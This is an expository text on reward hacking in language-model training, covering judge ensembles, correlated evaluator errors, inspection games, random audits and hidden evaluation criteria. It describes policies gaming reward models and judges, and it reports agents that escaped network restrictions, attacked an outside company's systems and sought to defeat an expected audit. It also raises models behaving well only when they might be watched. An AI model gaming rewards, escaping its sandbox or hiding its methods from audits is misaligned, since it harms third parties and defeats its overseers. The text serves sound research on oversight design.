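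They used the variance of the scores as the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested a version that subtracts the standard deviation. The table applies that version and the minimum to the example.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hack A | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
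| Hack B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hack C | 0.75, 0.75, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Hack D | 1.0, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Both rules defeat hack D as well as A and C, but neither defeats hack B. A lottery can replace the mean but not these rules, because every judge must score every response to find the minimum or measure the disagreement.

Their drawback is that one judge's mistaken objection can make a good answer lose. An excellent answer that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.77, which beats the honest answer's 0.7. It loses under both the minimum, which gives it 0.5, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which gives it 0.58.

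Early results favored the stricter rules. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard and flipped a quarter of its preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They used each ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. Choosing by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but choosing by the minimum or the penalized mean did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline and, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

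Eisenstein and colleagues found less encouraging results using human preference data. The rules generally performed about the same, with the mean usually best or close to it and the minimum worse overall. The stricter rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarization task.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also found no reliable difference between the mean and any of the other rules. It used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, compared with 10.8 percent for both the minimum and the penalized mean, and 7.5 percent for the best single evaluator. The model writing the answers was correct only 3 percent of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

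### Why shared pretraining leaves shared errors

The ensembles that Coste and colleagues studied had little variety. All five members started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same preference data. They differed only in a random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

Preference data show which of two typical answers people prefer, but they don't determine how to score the odd answers that a policy produces after much training. A reward model scores those answers using associations from pretraining. Reward models built from the same pretrained model share these associations, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

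Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, again varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But when one was used to select the highest-scoring response from a set, reward models with the same pretraining rated that response higher than those with different pretraining did, because they shared part of the first model's error.

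Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked better than those with shared pretraining. On the summarization task, with the largest reward models, answers selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with varied pretraining.

Even the varied ensembles shared weaknesses. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of those in the preference data. After training on summaries, the policy wrote about twice as much as before. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so they were real examples of hack B. Members with different pretraining seeds see different samples of the same kind of text, and they still learn from the same preference labels.

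Choosing judges from different model families does not guarantee that they make different errors. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models favored responses from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations. However, training against a reward model of the same family did not increase the share of the proxy gain that was unearned. This same-family bonus existed before training and barely grew under selection, and a bonus shared by all responses in a group does not affect the update.

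### How many judges a panel is worth

The value of averaging depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab give the standard formula for J judges whose errors have the same variance:

variance of the average error = variance of one judge's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, averaging divides the variance by J. If ρ is 1, averaging achieves nothing. The formula also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

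effective number of judges = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine language-model judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

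In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators with correlated errors were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also studied programs that pick the highest-scoring of K responses. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2 × variance of the average error × ln K), apart from any constant error for that prompt. A panel worth 1.5 evaluators lowers this limit by 18 percent compared with one judge, but choosing among 181 responses instead of 32 cancels that reduction.

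In two training experiments from 2026, using a panel of language models as the evaluator did not remove the errors the models shared. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on math problems, with the average score from four models by different developers as its reward. One of the four models was the policy itself. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. The policy's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

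The other experiment shows how a panel can pass on a shared blind spot. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know." An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

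Twelve of the 750 training questions asked for capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the models already answered these correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of a Llama model's twelve answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known. A majority vote of five judges did hardly better. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused to name 85 percent of these capitals in one case and 95 percent in the other.

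This result is informative about a lottery because of Yue and Vance's reward scheme, although they did not test one. If the program draws each judge equally often, the expected reward for an answer is the share of judges that accept it. This is higher than the 0.5 reward for "I don't know" only if more than half of the judges accept the answer, so the lottery favors the same choice as the majority vote. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three judges compared also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases.

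A lottery could still have removed part of the damage. When one judge rejected a known capital and another accepted it, models trained with the first judge refused it 11 to 17 percentage points more often. But some errors that judges don't share matter little. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized that answer for that question, and only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a whole kind of question, or about the form of an answer, such as its length, spread much further.

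Disagreement among judges can't reveal the errors they share. Three scores of 0.9 could mean that an answer deserves 0.9, or that it deserves 0.3 and every judge overrates it by 0.6. No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish these two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that detecting a shared error requires either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about how the judges err.

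## Inspection games: why an inspector with a limited budget randomizes

An audit can supply the outside evidence that a panel of judges lacks, but a developer can run only a limited number of audits. Arms-control inspectors faced the same problem during the Cold War. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn worked on it in the early 1960s, and their work started the theory of inspection games.

Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, argue that inspection has to be random because limited resources rule out watching everyone. This skips a step, because a limited budget also allows a fixed schedule. An inspector who can afford to check one item in five could check every fifth item, but anyone who knows the schedule can then cheat on the other four.

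### The two-player game

Suppose a supplier can cut corners on an item. The supplier gains 1 by doing so if the inspector doesn't check the item and loses 4 if the inspector does. The inspector loses 0.1 by checking an item and 1 if a bad item goes unchecked. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The supplier's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
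|---|---|---|
| Supplier cuts corners | −4, −0.1 | 1, −1 |
| Supplier complies | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector never checks, the supplier cuts corners every time. The inspector should then check everything, since 0.1 is less than 1. The supplier then complies, the checks become a waste of money, and the inspector stops. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, and a pure strategy involves no chance. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell one side would gain by switching.

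It does have one in which both sides randomize. If the inspector checks an item with probability *q*, cutting corners earns the supplier, on average,

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

This is zero when *q* is 0.2, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the inspector checks one item in five. The inspector loses 0.1 by checking an item and, by not checking it, loses an average amount equal to the share of bad items. The two losses are equal when 10 percent of items are bad. With 20 percent of items checked and 10 percent bad, neither side can do better by changing its behavior.

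Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a more general formula that allows for checks that miss things:

checking probability = gain ÷ (chance that a check finds the violation × (gain + penalty))

If a check finds only half of the violations in the items it covers, the inspector has to check 40 percent of items to deter cheating. If it finds fewer than one in five, the supplier gains by cheating even when the inspector checks everything. Audits by a gold judge that makes mistakes have the same weakness.

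### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce violations

If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, cheating stops being worthwhile once the checking probability reaches 0.1, so the inspector checks half as often. But the share of bad items stays at 10 percent, because it depends only on the inspector's costs. With fewer checks, the share of all items that are bad and go undetected rises from 8 to 9 percent.

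Kolokoltsov and colleagues recount that the political scientist George Tsebelis reached this conclusion about crime, finding that harsher sentences reduce policing at equilibrium but leave the crime rate unchanged. The result depends on what motivates the inspector. In their model, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine encourages checking and makes violations rarer. With the numbers above, violations would fall from 2 percent of items to 1 percent. If the inspector gains nothing from the fine, reducing violations requires cheaper checks instead. Halving the cost of a check to 0.05 would halve the share of bad items to 5 percent.

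### Commitment

The supplier in this game cheats occasionally because the inspector would stop checking if the supplier never cheated. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 how the game changes when the inspector can commit to a checking probability in advance. The inspector announces the probability and then follows a random device. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes this device as a roulette wheel that the other side can verify.

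If the inspector commits to checking slightly more than 20 percent of items, cheating loses money on average and the supplier always complies. The commitment has to be binding because the inspector is paying for checks that never find anything, and would skip them if it could decide each morning. The table compares the options.

| Inspection plan | Items checked | Bad items | Inspector's average loss per item |
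|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth item, on a known schedule | 20% | 80% | 0.82 |
| Every item | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Random, no commitment, penalty of 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Random, no commitment, penalty of 9 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Random, with commitment, penalty of 4 | just over 20% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Random, with commitment, penalty of 9 | just over 10% | 0% | 0.01 |

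If the inspector can't commit to a checking rate, it does no better by randomizing than by checking everything, and the harsher penalty doesn't help it. An inspector that can commit gets full compliance for a fifth of the cost of checking everything, and a harsher penalty saves it more. Von Stengel proves that the inspector gains from commitment whenever it prefers compliance to violation at the equilibrium checking rate. Commitment doesn't change the supplier's average payoff.

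### A few checks over many periods

An inspector who checks each item with probability 0.2 may check none of the next five items or all of them. Dresher instead studied an inspector with a fixed number of checks to spread over a larger number of periods, facing someone who can count the checks. After seeing the last check, a supplier can cheat without being caught.

The smallest case has two periods and one check. In Dresher's version, the supplier gets 1 for a successful violation and −1 for getting caught, which ends the game. Von Stengel solves such games backward. In the second period, the supplier complies and gets 0 if the inspector still has the check, and otherwise violates and gets 1. So if the inspector checks in the first period with probability *p*, complying in that period earns the supplier *p* on average, because it can violate safely later if the check has been used. Violating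 in the first period earns (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The two are equal when *p* is one third, and a similar calculation gives a one-third chance that the supplier violates in the first period. The inspector holds the check back two times in three because an unused check deters a violation in the second period.

The value of this small game then goes into the table for three periods, and so on upward. Von Stengel found a direct formula for the result. With *n* periods and *m* checks left, the inspector should check now with probability

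p = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m)

where the numbers *s* build up as in Pascal's triangle, s(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1) + s(n − 1, m), starting from s(n, 0) = 1 and s(n, n) = (1 + b)ⁿ. Here *b* is the penalty as a multiple of the gain.

Suppose the inspector has one check for five items, and the penalty is 4, as before. The formula gives a probability of 1/9 for checking the first item. If the check is still unused, the probability is 1/8 for the second item, 1/7 for the third, 1/6 for the fourth and 1 for the fifth. Overall, the inspector checks each of the first four items with probability 1/9 and the fifth with probability 5/9.

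The supplier can still profit by waiting for the check and then cutting corners on the remaining items. Four items remain if the check comes first, and three, two or one if it comes second, third or fourth, for an average gain of (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 9, or about 1.1. No other plan earns more. The supplier would gain 4 on a known schedule of every fifth item, and nothing under independent draws at 20 percent, because an earlier check doesn't help predict the next one. Randomizing keeps most of its benefit under a fixed budget, but loses some when the other side can see how much of the budget is left.

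Commitment helps less here as well. Von Stengel shows that the supplier then complies while checks remain and violates in every period after that. He suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall inspection frequency and use a public random device.

In this solution, the inspector's probabilities don't depend on how many violations the supplier plans or has already got away with, so the inspector can follow the same plan without knowing what happened in the periods it didn't check. Von Stengel proves that, under his assumptions, this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain from the violation.

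Instead of fully checking a random selection, an inspector can partially check everything. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe work by Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour on an inspector who divides its effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each additional unit of effort detects more than the last, and split its effort evenly if each detects less. Suppose the inspector has enough effort for one full check, which always finds a violation. Checking one party at random then gives a violation by either party a 50 percent chance of detection. This is better than splitting the effort if half a check finds 10 percent of violations, but worse if half a check finds 80 percent. A developer whose full test suite is expensive should therefore first find out whether running a few of its tests on every response would expose the same hacks.

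### Verification in contracts

Economists have studied the same question in lending. Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a borrower who alone knows how well a project has done and a lender who can find out at a cost. If the lender must either always or never verify a given report, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, allowed random verification in a similar model and found that it does better.

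For example, a lender might fund a project that is equally likely to return 10 or 4. The borrower must pay 7 after a good result and 4 after a bad one, and verification costs the lender 1. If the lender verifies every bad report, it spends 0.5 on average.

Suppose the lender instead verifies bad reports with probability *p* and takes everything from a borrower who lied. After a good result, an honest borrower keeps 3. A liar keeps 6 if the lender doesn't verify and nothing if it does, so honesty pays at least as well once *p* reaches one half. At that probability, the lender spends only 0.25 and keeps the borrower honest without verifying every bad report.

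Both plans require commitment, because a lender who knows that the borrower reports honestly has no reason to verify. The lender also can't drive *p* toward zero by raising the penalty, since the borrower has only 10 to lose. Mookherjee and Png found that rewarding people whom an audit shows to have been honest strengthens the incentive further.

In these contracts, the lender audits only suspicious reports. The equivalent in training would be to audit only responses with high proxy rewards, since there is no need to deter a hack that earns no reward.

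### Faked features, trained auditors and concealed evidence

Several papers from 2026 apply this theory to machine learning. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study scoring systems whose subjects adjust what they report. In their running example, a loan applicant needs one more point to qualify. Faking an asset report lowers the applicant's payoff by 0.2, inflating an income figure by 0.3, and earning a genuine credential by 0.6. An applicant the lender catches cheating ends up 2 worse off than one it accepts.

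A 5 percent chance of detection adds 0.1 to the price of either fake. Faking the asset report then costs 0.3 in all, so the applicant fakes it. At 40 percent the same fake costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The general condition is

probability of detection × loss if caught ≥ what the applicant saves by faking

For the asset report the saving is 0.4, so the threshold probability is again 0.2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti stress that the scoring rule creates this saving. If the lender doubles the weight on assets, the applicant needs to fake only half as much. The price of faking then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the threshold rises to 0.25. Similarly, a rubric that gives more weight to an easily faked criterion probably needs more auditing.

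Applicants in this model respond only to the expected fine, so frequent checks with mild penalties deter as well as rare checks with severe ones. But severe penalties do more harm to honest applicants whom the lender wrongly accuses. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts it prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

A developer may also train the auditor, and an auditor that learns from rewards has motives like those of the inspector without commitment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyze a solver that may give a bad answer and an auditor that earns a reward for catching it, pays for each audit and pays extra for a false alarm. At equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

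(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

With a catch worth 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and no extra cost for false alarms, the expression equals 0.9, as with the supplier. The solver's penalty does not appear in the expression. It affects only how often the auditor audits, so a harsher penalty leads to fewer audits without changing the solver's behavior.

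Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes code or declines to answer, and a second model tries to write a test that the code fails. After each round of training, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, favoring those that have recently worked well. The share of all responses that contained wrong code fell from 62 to 29 percent. It stayed at about 60 percent with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62 percent when the researchers trained only the Qwen model.

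On a separate benchmark of 400 coding tasks, the solver gave wrong code on 57 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it declined much more often and solved fewer tasks overall. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. The experiment varied the rewards and didn't compare random audits with scheduled ones, so it provides evidence against leaving a solver and an auditor to adapt to each other under fixed rewards, but little evidence about whether randomizing audits helps.

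*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's standard economic argument that inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. For people, limited wealth limits the penalty. A company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can set the penalty as high as it likes. In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits then deter every type of agent, provided that evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited.

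The supplier example shows why the draw has to stay hidden until the agent has acted. A supplier that knows which items the inspector will check cuts corners on the others and never pays a fine, so no penalty can deter it. Partial knowledge also weakens deterrence. Suppose a clue lets the supplier sort the items into two equal groups, one checked at 10 percent and the other at 30 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but each violation in the 10 percent group earns 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, on average. The inspector would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 9 to remove that profit.

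Destroying evidence has a similar effect, since an audit that can't find anything carries no expected fine. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. If an agent can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from making concealment harder or violations less profitable, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping.

They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorized means, but the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they got them. They kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat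 that check, which OpenAI's grader did not perform. The prospect of an audit produced more misconduct in this case because the agents saw hiding their methods as an option.

### What carries over to training

A training program can commit to an audit rate without the roulette wheel that Maschler's inspector needed, because the audit probability is a line of code that the program applies whether or not the last thousand audits found anything. The 10 percent violation rate therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary training with a fixed audit rate, where the committed version of the game is the better model. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) likewise assumes a designer who commits to a schedule of rewards. But people can edit the code, and a team whose audits have found nothing for a month has the same temptation as the inspector to cut the audit budget.

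The policy is less like the supplier. It doesn't know the audit probability or the fine, and during training it adjusts to sampled rewards instead of calculating a best reply. Kolokoltsov and colleagues studied a population that behaves in a somewhat similar way. Its members now and then compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The share of violators, *v*, then changes at a rate proportional to

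v × (1 − v) × (gain − chance of being caught × (gain + penalty))

With the supplier's numbers and perfect detection, the last factor is 1 − 5q, so violations spread when the inspector checks less than 20 percent of the time and shrink when it checks more. This threshold applies even though nobody calculates it. The first two factors make change slow when violations are rare, as they are for a policy that seldom produces a hack.

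If the inspector in this model reacts to the current crime rate instead of committing, crime never disappears, because the inspector inspects less as crime falls. The population settles at a mixture of violators and compliers. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver and an auditor that both learn gradually. They find that the two players don't generally converge to their mixed equilibrium, so training may not settle there.

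When a policy learns from samples, a higher penalty doesn't fully make up for less frequent checks. A supplier who calculates the expected payoff is deterred equally by a check on one item in five with a penalty of 4 and a check on one item in a thousand with a penalty of 999. But a policy that hacks collects an average of four rewards before its first penalty under the first plan, and 999 under the second. The exploited patterns in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues all took off within about 800 undeserved rewards, so under the second plan the hack could be well established before the first penalty.

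GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose a hack appears once in a group of eight responses, and the other seven all score 0. The hack scores 1 if the program doesn't audit it and −4 if the program does, which gives advantages of +2.65 and −2.65. A score of −400 would also give −2.65. The hack's average advantage is therefore positive unless the program audits at least half of such responses, however large the penalty.

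When honest responses in the group differ in score, a larger penalty has some effect, but in a group of eight every advantage stays between -2.65 and 2.65. Gans and Holden's point that a developer can choose any penalty holds for the reward as written, but much less for the update the policy receives. Not dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the 20 percent threshold on average, but it also produces rare, very large updates.

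The case against a known schedule is also weaker in training than in the game, because a policy that writes one response to one prompt can't observe an audit schedule or a rota of judges. The case is stronger if the schedule correlates with something the policy can observe, such as the prompt's topic or length. Agents that work through long tasks, keep notes and detect when someone has checked them are closer to Dresher's supplier, and for them drawing each audit independently has an advantage.

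Deterrence in training also doesn't guarantee good behavior where there are no audits. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that a policy punished for an act learns that the act is penalized if noticed. Training can score only observed behavior, so it can't distinguish a policy that always complies from one that complies when someone might be checking. The supplier behaves like the second policy, since it complies at a checking rate of 21 percent and cuts corners at 19 percent.

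## Hidden criteria and how agents spread their effort

Audits deter through penalties, but uncertainty about which criteria will count might improve behavior without any penalty. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea from Bentham to Bevan and Hood, who proposed in 2004 to make the assessment of England's hospitals more random because the hospitals were gaming a published list of performance indicators.

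Candidates who can't predict the questions might instead decide that studying isn't worth the effort. Much of the theory is about which of these responses to expect.

### When to announce what will count

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. Otherwise, they weigh the benefit of speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol, and they speed everywhere if there are few police.

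Suppose a course has 100 topics, the exam has room for 10 questions, and each missed question costs a student 10 in lost prospects. The student learns a topic if doing so costs less than the expected loss from skipping it:

expected loss = loss per missed question × number of questions ÷ number of topics that might come up

If the teacher announces the 10 topics, a student who skips one of them loses 10 points. If any of the 100 topics might come up, a student who skips one loses 1 point on average. If the teacher names 24 topics and draws the questions from those, a student who skips one of the 24 loses about 4.2 points on average. The table shows how many topics the student learns.

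| Cost of learning a topic | Teacher announces the 10 topics | Teacher draws from 24 named topics | Teacher draws from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As learning takes more effort, the best policy shifts from hiding the topics to announcing them. If the teacher could raise the loss per question to 100, the fully hidden exam would work best in every row, but Lazear takes the loss as given.

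The effort needed to learn a topic usually varies. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which this effort ranges from 0 to 1 and the loss per question is 0.5. If most topics are hard, its formulas imply that a student learns 2.5 topics on average for an announced exam and 0.25 for a hidden one. If most are easy, the student learns 7.5 on average for an announced exam and 9.75 for a hidden one.

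Lazear thinks this explains why teachers give young children the exact words for Friday's spelling test but tell graduate students only the general subject. The California Highway Patrol used the intermediate strategy on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

He also cites research by Daniel Koretz and colleagues on what happens when schools replace one standardized test with another. Scores drop at first and then rise over the years. But when researchers give students the old test again, they do worse on it than students did before the switch. Teaching had adapted to the test in use, much as a policy adapts to a fixed evaluator.

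Students in this model care only about their average loss, so the benefit of hiding the topics doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Hiding helps because 10 questions can lead students to study more than 10 topics. When there are too few questions for that, it is better to concentrate them on fewer topics, which can be chosen at random. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime.

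### Hidden weights on two tasks

An exam can cover only a few topics, but an employer may be able to measure everything a worker does. Ederer and colleagues ask whether hiding the criteria can help even then. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and finds one of them easier. The employer wants both tasks done but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier.

If the employer announces equal pay for both tasks, the worker does only the one they find easier. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if the employer knew which task the worker found harder. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because workers choose the contract that pays more for the task they already prefer. Ederer and colleagues prove that no announced set of contracts with a fixed rate for each task gets both types of worker to do both tasks.

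Suppose the employer instead tosses a coin to decide which task to pay for, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work. A worker who has put everything into one task then earns either a lot or nothing. A risk-averse worker dislikes this gamble and hedges by doing some of each. As long as the worker does both tasks, the gap in effort is

effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln(cost ratio) ÷ (risk aversion × pay rate)

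The cost ratio is the cost of a unit of effort on the harder task divided by its cost on the easier one. The table uses a cost ratio of 1.2 and a pay rate of 1.

| Risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A worker with no risk aversion ignores the harder task, just as under equal announced pay. Even for risk-averse workers, the lottery has a price, since the employer must pay them extra to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced contract is better for the employer in any of these cases:

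- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or the worker finds both equally easy.
- The worker isn't risk-averse enough for the lottery to produce effort on both tasks.
- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task.

Hiding the weights works better than disclosing them when the tasks are close substitutes for the worker but the employer badly needs both, provided that randomizing the weights can balance the worker's effort without costing the employer much. Ederer and colleagues prove this for workers who only slightly prefer one task, for very risk-averse workers whose output the employer measures accurately, and for cases where measurement errors are tiny or affect both tasks almost equally.

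Unlike an inspector, this employer doesn't need to commit to the odds in advance, and the result is the same if it chooses them while the worker is working. If it waits to see the output and then picks the cheaper way to pay, the worker balances the tasks even more, because the neglected task is likely to determine the pay. This amounts to paying by the minimum, the rule that Coste and colleagues tried with reward models.

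### Applicants who adapt to a classifier

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. A classifier accepts or rejects applicants, who can spend effort or money to change their features, such as a test score. In the basic version, these changes don't make anyone better qualified.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider applicants with scores from 1 to 100, where those who start at 50 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and an applicant gives up a third for each point they add to their score. If the pass mark is 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores and get in. A pass mark of 52 keeps them out, because even an applicant at 49 would give up as much as they gained from acceptance. But qualified applicants at 50 and 51 must now give up two thirds and one third to get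 in.

A lottery can remove the incentive to alter a score. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone up to 48, accepts applicants at 49 with probability 1/3 and at 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone from 51 up. Each extra point adds at most a third to the chance of acceptance, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining the point, so nobody alters a score. With one applicant at each score, the lottery makes two thirds of a mistake on average, while the pass mark of 52 makes none but requires a total effort of 1 from qualified applicants. In this example, the lottery is less accurate but wastes less overall.

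In other examples, Braverman and Garg find that a lottery is also more accurate than any fixed rule, though it never is when nobody manipulates. Their proofs cover only a single feature and applicants who know the acceptance probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The classifier also has to commit to the lottery, because once everyone reports true scores, the most accurate rule is a fixed pass mark of 50, which would bring the manipulation back. They suggest making the scores themselves noisier, since it is easier to withhold information from the classifier than to ensure that it doesn't use information it has. In some of their examples, noise improves accuracy and removes a disadvantage for a minority for whom manipulation is harder or easier than it is for the majority.

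A training program doesn't need this lottery, because it can give partial credit. For a policy that maximizes average reward, a fixed score of 1/3 creates the same incentive as a one-in-three chance of a full point, without adding noise.

When applicants can be tested on several features, a lottery can force them to prepare for more than one test. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) give the example of a firm that tells candidates its coding interview will cover either problem solving or algorithms, without saying which. Suppose there are 100 strong candidates and 10 weak ones, a job is worth 1 to each of them, and anyone who has prepared for the chosen topic passes. The firm either announces the topic or draws it with equal odds after candidates have prepared.

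| Cost of preparing one topic | Mistakes if the firm announces the topic | Mistakes if the firm draws it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for strong candidates, 0.6 for weak ones | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 10 | 100 |

When the firm announces the topic, everyone prepares it and the 10 weak candidates get in. Under the draw, a strong candidate in the first row can guarantee a job by preparing both topics, which takes 0.6 units of effort, while a weak candidate would need 1.2. In the second row, strong candidates also need 1.2 units to prepare both topics, and preparing one takes 0.6 for a half chance of a job. Nobody prepares, so the firm turns away all 100 people it wanted.

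*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows more generally that the best randomized classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because a randomized classifier can put all its probability on one rule. The paper also concludes that the best randomized classifier is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rules make some mistakes and at least two of them require different manipulations. Both rows of the table meet these conditions, yet in the second row no choice of odds beats announcing a topic.

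The reason is that their proof assumes the applicants' best response is the worst one for the classifier. This holds when only unqualified applicants need to change anything. If qualified applicants also have to prepare, discouraging them causes classification mistakes. A policy usually has to do some work to satisfy a rubric even when its answer is honest, so the assumption fits poorly there.

Hikri and Rosenfeld don't use probabilities. Their firm publishes a set of possible rules and privately picks one, and candidates prepare only if they can pass every rule in the set. This is stronger than ordinary risk aversion. A candidate who already knows one topic would spend up to 1 to learn the other, although doing so raises the chance of a job by only a half. When candidates are this cautious, a set of rules can separate strong from weak more accurately than any single rule of the same type,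 even if no one gamed that rule. But adding rules never makes it easier for qualified people to make sure they pass, and it can deter some of them entirely. An intermediate amount of ambiguity gives the best results.

### The case against hiding the rule

In the second row of the interview example, hiding the topic hurts honest candidates most, because they no longer know what to prepare. It also favors candidates with connections. A weak candidate who learns the topic from a friend at the firm can prepare it for 0.6 and get a job worth 1, while strong candidates without such a friend skip the interview. Announcing the topic would give everyone the same information. Lazear notes that raising the stakes of a test also gives people more reason to find out what will be on it.

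People who don't know the rule also have to guess it, and their guesses can make the classifier less accurate. Geary and Gouk describe work by Ghalme and colleagues on applicants who infer a hidden rule from past decisions. Under certain assumptions, keeping the rule secret considerably lowers the classifier's accuracy.

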